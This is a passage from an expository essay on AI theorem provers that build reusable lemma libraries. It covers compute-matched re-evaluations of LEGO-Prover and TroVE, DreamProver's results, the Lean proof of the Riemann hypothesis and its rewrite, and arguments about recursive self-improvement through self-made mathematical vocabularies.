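The baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, is a simple method that prompts the model to turn the informal proof directly into an Isabelle proof and fills gaps with standard tools. With some of the newer models, LEGO-Prover outperformed this baseline when both had the same number of attempts. But Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated from the price of the model calls that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing with the GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the results when they reduced the number of LEGO-Prover attempts to match the baseline's computing.

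| Model and share of miniF2F test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The 10% samples contain only about 24 problems, so one problem changes the result by about four percentage points. With o3-mini, equal compute also limited LEGO-Prover to four attempts per problem, which gave the library little time to grow. For the GPT-4o models, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also gave the baseline as much compute as LEGO-Prover's full runs. The baseline still did about as well or better throughout. They couldn't afford this test with o3-mini.

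TroVE's advantage nearly disappeared in the same way. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found that the baseline's accuracy rose from the reported 12% to 24% when it could generate 15 solutions per question, as TroVE does. TroVE scored 25% after they fixed a bug that had lowered its score, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that most of TroVE's advantage had come from extra computing.

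These results count against two systems but leave open whether language models can benefit from a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that their test problems may have offered no opportunity for reuse. Competition problems are varied, and the proof system's library or the model often already contains the facts they share.

### Problems that share lemmas

Reuse is easier to find in software and hardware verification, where proofs that code or circuits work as intended often need the same few facts. The system in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) starts each problem with an empty library, and had to prove one general fact again in more than fifty runs. Each repeat used part of a fixed budget, which could determine whether the system finished the hardest proofs. The paper favors better automation over a special library as a remedy, but either would have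 avoided the repeated work.

*VeriBase* (2026) reports a system that keeps the theorems it proves. Of 661 successful results across several models, 173 explicitly refer to a stored theorem, and this count misses references in shortened form. For example, the system solved a problem about the largest number of people in a waiting room and stored two theorems about the maximum of a list. It later used both in a problem about covering a range with intervals. One model solved the second problem in 213 seconds with the library but ran out of time without it.

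*CircuitProver* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tests the same model with and without a reusable theorem library on 63 hardware tasks, allowing at most 40 rounds of checking in Lean. The library raised the number of tasks solved from 58 to 63, or from 60 to 63 when the model also received advice on how to prove such theorems. The limit counts only work on the tasks themselves, and the test could not show a larger benefit because the model solved every task with the library.

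### DreamProver's smaller library

DreamProver, from April 2026, is a more careful attempt to learn lemmas that are useful for many problems. It uses DreamCoder's alternation of "wake" and "sleep" phases but doesn't train the language model, so all the learning takes place in the library. For each area of mathematics, it starts with an empty library and about 100 training problems, and runs through five cycles.

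In the wake phase, the model tries to prove the training problems with the current library. If a direct attempt fails, it writes a proof sketch with gaps and turns each gap into a separate theorem. It checks that these theorems would complete the original proof, and may break them down further, up to three levels deep. This produces many small theorems, most of them too specific to store as they are.

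The sleep phase turns them into general lemmas in several steps:

1. The model describes each theorem in ordinary language, including how difficult it is and which known theorems would help to prove it.
2. A clustering algorithm groups theorems with similar descriptions.
3. The model proposes lemmas that could help prove the theorems in each group. The system keeps a candidate only if its logical structure is close enough to that of at least one theorem in the group.
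4. The system removes near-duplicates, and drops the least-used lemmas once the library is full.
5. The model has to prove each new lemma in Lean before it can stay.

The finished library has fewer than 100 lemmas, so they all fit in the prompt and DreamProver doesn't need to select among them. On a new problem, it first tries a direct proof and then a sketch with one level of decomposition.

Its developers tested which parts mattered on 154 inequality problems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

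| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated refinement | 76 |
| One pass, without clustering | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One pass with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover | 61 |

Without clustering, the system treats each small theorem separately and stores far too many lemmas. *DreamProver* attributes the score of 53 to the difficulty of finding the useful ones. An unhelpful lemma can do harm because it takes up part of the prompt and may suggest a wrong approach. Vampire likewise lost nearly all its gains when given 12,000 of Wernhard's lemmas. But the difference between 53 and 55 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that a well-chosen library nearly doubled the number of problems solved and a badly chosen one gave no benefit.

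Repeated refinement also takes more computation than a single pass. Some of the improvement from 76 to 104 may therefore come from having five chances to find good lemmas, although this is a legitimate way to build a better library.

### Four checks for a claim that a library helps

The disputes over LEGO-Prover and TroVE suggest four checks for such a claim:

- Proofs of problems that played no part in building the library should use its lemmas.
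- The system should solve fewer problems when researchers remove the library and change nothing else.
- The version without a library should have the same total amount of computing, including whatever the other version spent on building its library.
- Researchers should find out whether the model already knew the lemmas.

A library can be useful even if the model had learned every lemma in it during training, but then the library's usefulness is not evidence that the system discovered anything.

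DreamProver does well on reuse. Its lemmas come from training problems that are separate from the test problems, so even one use in a test proof counts as reuse. Of the 155 lemmas in its three main libraries, 83 appear in proofs of test problems. *DreamProver* reports 58%, which is the average of the percentages for the three areas. Of the 167 test problems it solved, 118 have proofs that use at least one stored lemma. Reuse is most frequent for inequalities, where 35 lemmas were used a total of 93 times. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used a total of 37 times, so at least 21 of them were used only once.

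DreamProver also solved more inequality problems with its library than without it, 104 compared with 55. In the other areas, the main comparison is with Hilbert, another language-model system, which shares its name with the logical systems from the first section. Hilbert breaks problems down but doesn't keep lemmas for later problems. DreamProver solved more problems than Hilbert in all three areas, by an average of 61%.

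Hilbert differs from DreamProver in more than the library, since it also uses a specialized prover and allows two levels of decomposition. With GPT-5.3-Codex, Hilbert solved 89 of the inequality problems. DreamProver solved 104, which is 49 more than its own version without a library but only 15 more than Hilbert. For inequalities, better search can apparently provide much of the library's benefit.

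### Including the cost of building the library

*DreamProver* reports that its system uses 48% fewer output tokens per problem than Hilbert, but this figure leaves out the tokens used to build the libraries. An appendix gives the number used per training problem, so the library tokens can be included. The last row of the table divides each library's tokens among the test problems in its area, assuming 100 training problems. The figures are in millions of output tokens per test problem, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

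| | Inequalities | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| DreamProver, solving only | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| DreamProver, solving and building | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.83 |

Most of the saving in tokens disappears in the first two areas, and in combinatorics DreamProver ends up using more tokens than Hilbert. Over all three areas, the two systems used almost the same number, about 260 million each. DreamProver solved 167 problems and Hilbert solved 122, so DreamProver's advantage doesn't come just from extra computing. In this respect its result is much stronger than LEGO-Prover's.

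The tokens spent building a library also matter less when more problems use it. At these rates, the combinatorics library would need about 85 problems to save as many tokens as it took to build, but the test set has only 43. The most informative comparison, which is still missing, would give DreamProver's version without a library the tokens that the full system spent building one, to see how many more than 55 inequalities it could solve.

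### Lemmas the model already knew

DreamProver gives little evidence of discovery. The sample of its inequality library includes the inequalities of Schur, Hölder and Nesbitt, and the number theory sample includes Fermat's little theorem and Euler's criterion. *DreamProver* reports that the lemmas the system proposes are typically well-known theorems. Some, such as the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, are already in Mathlib.

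The library can still be useful because knowing a theorem is different from having a formal proof of it. Nesbitt's inequality, for instance, states that for positive a, b and c,

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2.

A model may have learned this inequality but still fail to prove it in Lean during another proof. If DreamProver's library has an exact statement that Lean has already checked, the model can cite it in one step. Listing the theorem in the prompt also serves as a hint to use it.

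To measure how much the cycles of refinement add, researchers could ask the model to list 41 useful inequalities before it sees any training problems, have it prove them in Lean, and use those as the library. If this library worked as well as the 41 lemmas DreamProver learned, the benefit would come from having a list of standard theorems, however the system obtained it.

DreamProver was also tested in two areas outside Mathlib, plane geometry and the theory of machine learning. In geometry, GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved one of the 29 high-school competition and olympiad problems, and DreamProver solved 14. In machine learning theory, the model alone solved 59 of 122 problems, and DreamProver solved 95. Working alone, the model received the relevant axioms and theorems and had 32 attempts, but it didn't break problems down as DreamProver does, so these gains can't all be due to the library.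 The geometry lemmas include the angle sum of a triangle and other textbook facts. The model already knew the mathematics in these areas, though it may not have seen it formalized.

### Comparing relevant and random proofs

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful control in which the model receives randomly chosen items from the same library. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 attempted 9,968 competition-style theorems, and its 5,546 correct proofs became the library. To keep the test from rewarding near-copies, Ye and colleagues had five language models compare each of 1,000 test theorems with the most similar library items, then removed every theorem that at least two models flagged, leaving 744.

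The model had one attempt at each. It solved 49.5% with no examples, 49.6% with eight random proofs from the library in its prompt, and 53.4% with the eight most relevant ones. With 64 relevant proofs, the gain over no examples rose from 3.9 to 5.3 points. Random proofs barely helped, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having more proofs in the prompt. In most newly solved cases, the model's proof didn't copy any of the examples word for word. Past proofs thus helped as examples to adapt, the kind of reuse that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had looked for in LEGO-Prover and not found.

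The comparison doesn't count the attempts used to build the library, which numbered up to 9,968. The gain of 3.9 points is about 29 theorems. The same number of attempts would have given the model about 13 more tries at each test theorem, which could well have solved more than 29 of them. Unlike the extra tries, however, the library could also help with other problems.

Ye and colleagues also constructed artificial problems in which later theorems depend on lemmas from earlier ones. Their full system solved 19.8% of these when its library could grow, and 7.3% when they emptied the library before each problem. This shows that the system can use a library when there is something to reuse, but not how often real problems have such a structure. The second paper by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had called for an artificial test like this, in which researchers know which lemmas are useful.

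### Why these results don't carry over to provers that start from axioms

DreamProver relies on its model's knowledge of mathematics at nearly every step. The model breaks problems down, describes the resulting theorems, identifies relevant known theorems, and proposes the general lemma behind a group of special cases. A network with random initial parameters can do none of this. It would have to learn from its own proofs what makes a lemma general or useful, and the experiments with growing lemma libraries have only begun to show how.

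People also choose the training problems, from the same areas of mathematics as the test problems. If inequality problems often depend on Schur's inequality, a system that works through 100 of them has a good chance of identifying it as useful. A prover that writes its own conjectures has no human-chosen problems to indicate which lemmas will be useful.

A language model can often cite a new lemma correctly as soon as it appears in the prompt, because its training data included many examples of theorems in use. A small policy trained from scratch first needs examples of how the lemma is used (see the theory section). DreamProver's success with a library of new entries therefore doesn't show that a small policy would benefit from new entries as quickly.

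LEGO-Prover's failure doesn't carry over to provers that start from axioms either. A language model without an external library can still draw on thousands of theorems from its training, so a few more lemmas may make little difference. A prover that starts from axioms has only the lemmas it stores, so they could help it far more. The no-library control would measure the value of all its lemmas, whereas for a language model it measures only what the library adds to what the model learned in training.

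## What large proving systems in use show about new lemmas and definitions

AI systems that prove hard theorems now write far more lemmas and definitions than any of the experiments described so far. Their results show how well others can use machine-written mathematics as a library, but not how far a prover would get from axioms alone, because these systems start from human mathematics through a pretrained model, Mathlib or both.

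In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that formal search had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. We can learn little from these totals about new lemmas and definitions, because a system could reach them with a library of powerful new lemmas or with none. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is more informative because its whole library is public.

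### The library behind the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with real part above 1, extended to other values of s. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This would limit how irregularly the primes can be spread.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20 as Lean code, without a paper. It also covers the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) says this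 is about seven times the size of Mathlib.

Two of the files state the theorems and prove them from results in the others. Jay reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the archive. The rest is a library built to support it, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. The proof depends on long chains of files, the longest of which has 203 files, each importing the next.

Most of these tools are probably new to Lean but not to mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The proof obtains it from theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds like those of Iwasawa theory, all of which number theorists had used for decades. Standard analysis then shows that a zero with real part above ½ would contradict the bound, and a symmetry of the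 zeta function rules out zeros with real part below ½.

Putting a known theory into Lean takes skill, since somebody has to choose definitions that are correct and convenient to use. Deciding that a concept nobody has named is worth defining takes a different skill. HR and FERMAT attempted this on a much smaller scale.

### Which definitions people had to check

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the day after its release. Mathlib already contained the statement about the zeta function, and experts had vetted it. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

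Nobody had to read the archive's own definitions for this, because definitions are conservative, which means they make nothing new provable in the old vocabulary (see the first section). Even if the archive's definition of a theta lift were wrong, the proof would still establish the Riemann hypothesis, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's terms.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that three of them belong to the release itself, and that in two of these a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros. The statements concern zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. To see why "strictly" matters, take the L-function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta sum. It equals

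(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × ζ(s),

and the first factor is 0 whenever 2ˢ = 1. This happens at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. If the statement had allowed a real part of exactly 0, it would have been false.

No proof of a false statement will pass the checker, so people can notice the error. A condition that excluded too many zeros would be harder to notice, because the checker would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem that still carried the famous name.

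Although its proof was correct, the archive as released was a poor library for proving other theorems. Conservativity no longer protects someone who uses it for a different theorem. A lemma about theta lifts is useful elsewhere only if "theta lift" means what other mathematicians mean by it, so anyone reusing the lemma has to check the definition too. According to Jay, only one of the 175,187 files had any comments to help with this. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* also notes that the archive declares no license, so other people had no clear permission to build on it.

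### Trimming the code and rewriting it

In a project Jay describes, volunteers first tried to shorten the archive by removing code that the final theorems don't depend on. This would have cut at most about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. Dehaye (2026) records in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that by November 26 the wider Lean community had cut the archive by about a fifth, from 17.5 to 13.7 million lines.

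On November 25, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, with colleagues and Claude, released two rewritten versions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed all his checks and proves the same five theorems as the original.

| Version | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | — | about 17.4 million | 175,187 |
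| Readable edition | about 300,000 | about 478,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | about 113,000 | 792 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the rewrite takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib.

Sernau disclosed only a little about the method, in remarks that Jay quotes. He expanded the definitions to get a long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let him simplify across file boundaries. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. For example, the rewrite does without the material on Vandiver's conjecture, a topic in algebraic number theory.

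The first of these steps resembles the algorithm of Hetzl and colleagues described in the theory section, which also starts from a flat proof and searches it for better lemmas. Sernau can't have expanded everything, since a single Mathlib entry can unfold to 10¹⁰⁴ terms, but even partial expansion can expose patterns that the old definitions had hidden. Trimming can't do this because it leaves the remaining definitions unchanged. The gap between saving a fifth and saving more than 97% suggests that the way the original library divided up the mathematics was a bigger problem than its unused material.

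The line counts don't show how much of the reduction came from better definitions, though. Some came from the new arguments, and the original was unusually wasteful. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he had been "yoloing a lot in there" and that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

The two editions also test compression as a measure of quality. The compact edition proves the same theorems as the readable one in a quarter of the lines of code, so a score based on length alone would rank it higher. But the Lean community adopted the readable edition as the new basis for its work. People who have to understand and extend a library will accept extra length in return for structure and explanation.

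### What happened to the rewritten library

The community's project had merged more than 6,000 proposed changes within a week of the original release, at up to 460 an hour. After it adopted the readable edition, Dehaye, a mathematician working on his own version, counted over 2,000 further changes by the morning of November 27. But the number of declarations (definitions, lemmas and similar items) on which the final theorem depends had fallen by only 1.5%, and the total number of lines had risen slightly.

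Dehaye interprets this as a local minimum, a state that no small change can improve. Two days is a short time, and some of the changes may have had other aims, such as clearer documentation. Still, the compact edition shows that a much shorter version was possible.

Dehaye's own contribution shows how hard it is to judge a lemma in isolation. He identified the Giambelli identity, a result about determinants from combinatorics, as the next step towards a better proof, and submitted a Lean version to Lean Pool, a new venue for sharing such work. He says the identity doesn't shorten the current proof by itself and could do so only as part of a larger reorganization, which he lacked the resources to carry out. A rule that kept only lemmas that immediately shorten a proof would reject it, even if he is right about its value.

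He also describes a dispute about a definition. Number theorists have one way to measure the size of a number for each prime, and another given by the ordinary absolute value. They call these ways "places" and have more than one convention for scaling them. At the place for the absolute value, the shortened proof uses a positive constant whose value it never computes, so the proof checker can't help to choose a convention. The community was about to follow historical precedent, and Dehaye thought that other mathematicians might disagree.

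Later proofs would have to build on that choice, so it is worth arguing over. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues more generally that such effort is worthwhile because Lean becomes easier to use as more people add to its shared library.

The files of the original archive import one another heavily, and the community has rebuilt the results, but so far both the imports and the rebuilding serve the same five theorems. By the standard of the previous section, the library would count as useful once proofs of other theorems cite its lemmas. The rewrite has removed two obstacles to such reuse, since the readable edition has extensive documentation and its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use and modify it.

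Adding a machine-written lemma to Mathlib takes more than a proof that passes a checker. A person must also decide that the lemma belongs in the library, judging its statement as well as its proof. MathlibLemma, a project that aims to produce reusable lemmas, generated 1,506 with checked proofs, and Mathlib's maintainers merged a small pilot set. The pilot is too small to show what share of the 1,506 would pass the same review. Maintainers who accept a lemma are still only predicting that people will use it.

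### New concepts or new combinations

Mathematicians disagree about whether AI systems form concepts or only combine existing ones very effectively. The Riemann hypothesis is a useful case because people had predicted what a proof would require. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador recounts this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and writes that the proof does not seem to use a new type of mathematics, at least from what mathematicians understand of it so far.

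Zador compares the Riemann proof's method to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching further than a person could. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio had a similar impression that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres's roundup of reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

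Breadth fits the view that the system recombined what people had already built, but Zador's figures are rough. He says that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting, using the names of files and results. The map of the original code uses a different automatic classifier, whose labels match a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. Breadth also doesn't rule out the second half of Tao's prediction, a new connection between areas, which can itself be a new idea.

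One step in the proof looks like such an idea. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding theorem long before in a simpler setting, where certain functions take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. The chain has about √x links for a sum over numbers up to x. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length.

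Theta lifts are an old concept, and a chain of them is easy to define. The original step was seeing that a long chain could serve the same purpose as repeated vanishing. Mathematicians often form concepts this way, by noticing that two different things serve the same purpose and naming what they share, as they did with filters and limits. On this evidence, the system did more than look up and combine known results.

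It is hard to say how much of the idea was Claude's, because Alpöge had chosen the simpler setting as a model and steered the work towards a comparable situation for whole numbers. Torres summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), leaves open how much of Alpöge's success reflects his skill with AI rather than better models and more computing power.

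People who see concept-making as human work can also point out that the proof, when it appeared, did not show mathematicians why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide to the zeta case within two days, with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so the central part of the argument still exists only as Lean code.

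In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners argued more broadly in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the real goal is understanding and that solutions are only a proxy for it, although they accepted that AI can solve major problems. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett discusses, asked mathematicians to place more value on "canonicalization", by which he means finding the right proof of a result instead of keeping the first one. This usually involves finding the right definitions.

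Claude has begun to do some of this work too. It wrote all the code and documentation of Sernau's rewrite, with direction and suggestions from people, and so made thousands of decisions about what to name, what to state as a lemma and how to explain it to a person. These decisions made the proof at least 36 times shorter, and other people chose to build on them. It isn't yet known whether the new vocabulary helps mathematicians think, which is its main test. When Anthropic released the rewrite, no mathematician had read all of it. Dehaye, who examined it soon afterwards, wrote that it still wasn't the proof he would find elegant.

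## What a self-made vocabulary adds to arguments about recursive self-improvement

Claude's rewrite made the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at least 36 times shorter, but it was one improvement to one library. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the next one easier to obtain. For a prover that invents its own vocabulary, the argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Better concepts and lemmas shorten proofs.
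2. Shorter proofs bring harder theorems within reach of the same search.
3. The harder theorems and their proofs suggest better concepts.
4. The prover adds these concepts to its library and starts again from a stronger position.

Proof theory supports the claim that well-chosen concepts and lemmas shorten proofs. Whether a prover can then prove harder theorems also depends on how well its policy has learned to use those concepts and lemmas. The claim that harder theorems lead a prover to better concepts has the least evidence. DreamCoder built new functions out of its earlier inventions, but FERMAT made little use of prime numbers after finding them.

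### Versions of the argument

Good (1965) gave the general form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the outcome of self-improvement depends on how much more ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, started in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, self-improvement might fizzle out, grow at a steady percentage like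 the world economy, or speed up far beyond anything in human history.

McAllester (2020), in *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, asks whether a program could master mathematics as AlphaZero mastered chess and Go, starting with only the rules. The self-improvement loop needs a goal that doesn't come from a list of human problems, and McAllester proposes one, though he doesn't predict runaway growth. The program would classify the examples of a concept, counting two as the same if they differ only in how their elements are labeled. Two finite sets are the same in this sense if their elements can be paired off exactly, so classifying finite sets gives one class for each size, and these classes are the natural numbers. AM found numbers in much this way, but only because it happened to weaken its definition of equality, whereas MathZero would find them by pursuing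 its goal of classification.

Poesia and colleagues hope for a "compute-bound" agent, which depends on removing two limits of Minimo: its fixed library and its need to list every legal step. They write only that removing these limits "might" produce such an agent.

Axiom, a company that aims to build an AI mathematician, comes closest to making the whole argument. Its mission statement describes a conjecturer and a prover that share a growing store of definitions, theorems and proofs. In what Axiom calls a "self-reinforcing" loop, a richer store allows more sophisticated conjectures, attempts to prove them train better models, and better models produce more interesting conjectures. However, the store starts with existing mathematics, not just axioms, and the statement includes no estimate of how strong the reinforcement would be.

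### How fast the library would grow

A simple model shows why the strength matters. Suppose a prover starts with N = 100 useful results, and each generation of training and search adds

10 × (N/100)ᵏ

more. The exponent k describes how the size of the library affects the next gain. If k = 0, size makes no difference. If k = 1, a library twice as large gains twice as much per generation, and if k = 2, it gains four times as much. A negative k means that a larger library makes further progress harder.

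| k | After 3 generations | After 10 generations | After 15 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 127 | 175 | 202 |
| 0 | 130 | 200 | 250 |
| 1 | 133 | 259 | 418 |
| 2 | 137 | 613 | about 1.6 million |

In all four cases the library improves the prover, but growth outpaces every fixed percentage rate only when k is above 1. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the condition, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This corresponds to k = 1 if δ is a percentage and k = 0 if δ is a fixed amount.

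Counting generations can also mislead about speed. If the computing needed for a generation grows in proportion to the library, the gain per unit of computing scales with the library's size to the power k − 1. A prover with k = 1 would add the same number of results per unit of computing throughout, even though its library grew exponentially with the number of generations.

The argument that self-improvement would fizzle is that the computing needed for most searches grows exponentially with depth. In Yudkowsky's version, an investment of w yields log(w), and reinvesting this yields log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first reinvestment raises the return by only 0.007, and the second by less than 0.00001. His example is chess, where exponentially more computing increases search depth only linearly. Blind proof search is similar. With four possible moves at each step,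 doubling the computing lets a search cover proofs only half a move longer.

A library is a possible way around this. A search can stay at seven moves while each move stands for a longer argument, as the growing lemma library allowed. The depth of the proofs, measured in steps from the axioms, can then grow exponentially without a deeper search. This is the main thing a self-made library adds to the general argument. But deeper proofs aren't necessarily more useful, because a series of lemmas about D → (A → A), each built on the last, can be as deep as any other.

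### What the experiments suggest about k

Estimating k requires comparing gains at two library sizes with the same effort per generation. If the library doubles and the gain grows by a factor of g, k is the base-2 logarithm of g. No published experiment makes this comparison for a prover that invents definitions, and experiments with lemmas or fixed vocabularies give only hints about k.

Ota and colleagues set the number of lemmas added in each generation as part of the experiment's design, so that number can't be used as evidence. Minimo's improvements became smaller in the final rounds, but its library never grew. DreamProver did better with five cycles than with one, but it kept its library below 100 lemmas and its developers compared only the final results. FERMAT had trouble using new concepts because its graph had grown too large, which suggests a negative k for a library that keeps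 nearly everything.

Chen and Li's theorem guarantees that the number of learned theorems grows by a fixed percentage per round, as with k = 1. But that count includes theorems that differ only by multiplications by e, while k concerns only useful theorems.

These hints suggest low returns, but they are weak evidence about longer runs because Minimo ran for five rounds and Ota and colleagues' prover for six. After five generations in the model above, k = 0 gives 150 results and k = 1 gives 161, a difference that random variation between runs could easily hide.

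### Can a prover learn anything from axioms?

Some objections, if correct, would rule out large gains from self-improvement regardless of experimental results. One is that a prover that starts from axioms can't learn anything new, because the axioms already determine every theorem.

Information theory appears to support this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can list every consequence of the Hilbert system's three axioms, so by this measure the endless list contains no more information than the program. Yudkowsky discusses a definition from a 2010 paper by Mahoney, under which a system improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity increases. In an isolated deterministic system, that complexity can grow no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that inventing powerful technology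 requires this increase.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence at once. They therefore leave out what an observer with limited power can gain from computation. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but most people who know the number will still learn something from the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97. AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm and became better than any human player, yet the standard measures imply that it learned almost nothing.

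Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a limited observer can extract from data. Among all models that run within a given computing limit, they choose the one that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model. A rough way to estimate it is to plot a network's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. This area is small for repetitive data, because the network learns the pattern quickly, and for random data, because the error hardly falls.

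Minimo's padded statements would probably score low on epiplexity, because a network soon learns to remove multiplications by e. The measure might therefore help a prover judge its own theorems. But Finzi and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't guarantee that what the network has learned will help with a particular task.

Their reply refutes the claim that nothing can be learned from axioms. But in the returns model, it shows only that the gain per generation can be above zero, which doesn't constrain the value of k.

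### Gödel's limits and the appeal of new axioms

Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what provers for arithmetic or set theory can achieve. The theorems apply to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a system can neither prove nor refute some statements of arithmetic, and it can't prove its own consistency. The theorems don't apply to propositional logic, where the Hilbert system proves every valid formula.

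Definitions are conservative, which means that any theorem that can be stated without them can also be proved without them. New axioms, however, can let a system prove statements it couldn't prove before. McAllester gives the example of a Grothendieck universe, a set large enough to contain a model of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can't prove that such a set exists, but he assumes one in the foundation for MathZero.

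The ceiling seems far above most of the mathematics that people do. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses methods that Alexander Grothendieck set out with the help of such universes, but the theorem does not depend on them, according to *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023), a discussion of work by Colin McLarty. McLarty adds a theory of classes to a set theory weaker than ZFC, and cut elimination shows that the addition is conservative.

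New axioms can also shorten proofs of theorems that the old axioms already prove. Gödel stated a result of this kind in 1936, and it is known as his speed-up theorem. For some choices of new axiom, no computable function limits how much longer the old proofs can be. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a short argument for a general version:

1. Let T be a system of the kind described above, and let A be a statement that T can't prove. If we add A as an axiom, then "A or B" has a very short proof for any statement B, because A alone implies it.
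2. Suppose a computable function did limit how much longer T's own proofs could be. A program could then calculate the maximum length for a proof of "A or B" in T, try every proof up to that length, and so determine whether T proves it.
3. T proves "A or B" exactly when T with "not A" as an axiom proves B. The program could therefore decide what this second system proves.
4. No program can do that, because the second system is consistent and includes arithmetic. So there is no such limit.

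By contrast, removing all the lemmas from a proof in first-order logic lengthens it by at most a tower of exponentials, which is enormous but computable. So in principle, a prover could gain more from new axioms than from any lemmas or definitions.

But a proof checker can't determine whether a new axiom is true. If the prover in the propositional experiments adopted the schema A → B (see the first section), it could prove any formula in three moves. Its proofs would score very well on any measure that rewards short proofs, but they would be worthless. A prover that improves itself by choosing axioms needs an independent justification for them, and mathematicians have no mechanical test for whether an axiom is true.

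### EURISKO, Chollet and the record of self-improvement

The obvious historical counterexample is EURISKO, which Lenat designed to improve its own heuristics but which found no powerful ones for set theory or number theory. Its failure is stronger evidence against handwritten rules than against learning, because EURISKO had no network that could train on examples of a new concept in use and no prover to catch its mistakes. But it also shows that a system can edit its own rules for improvement without getting steadily better at improving.

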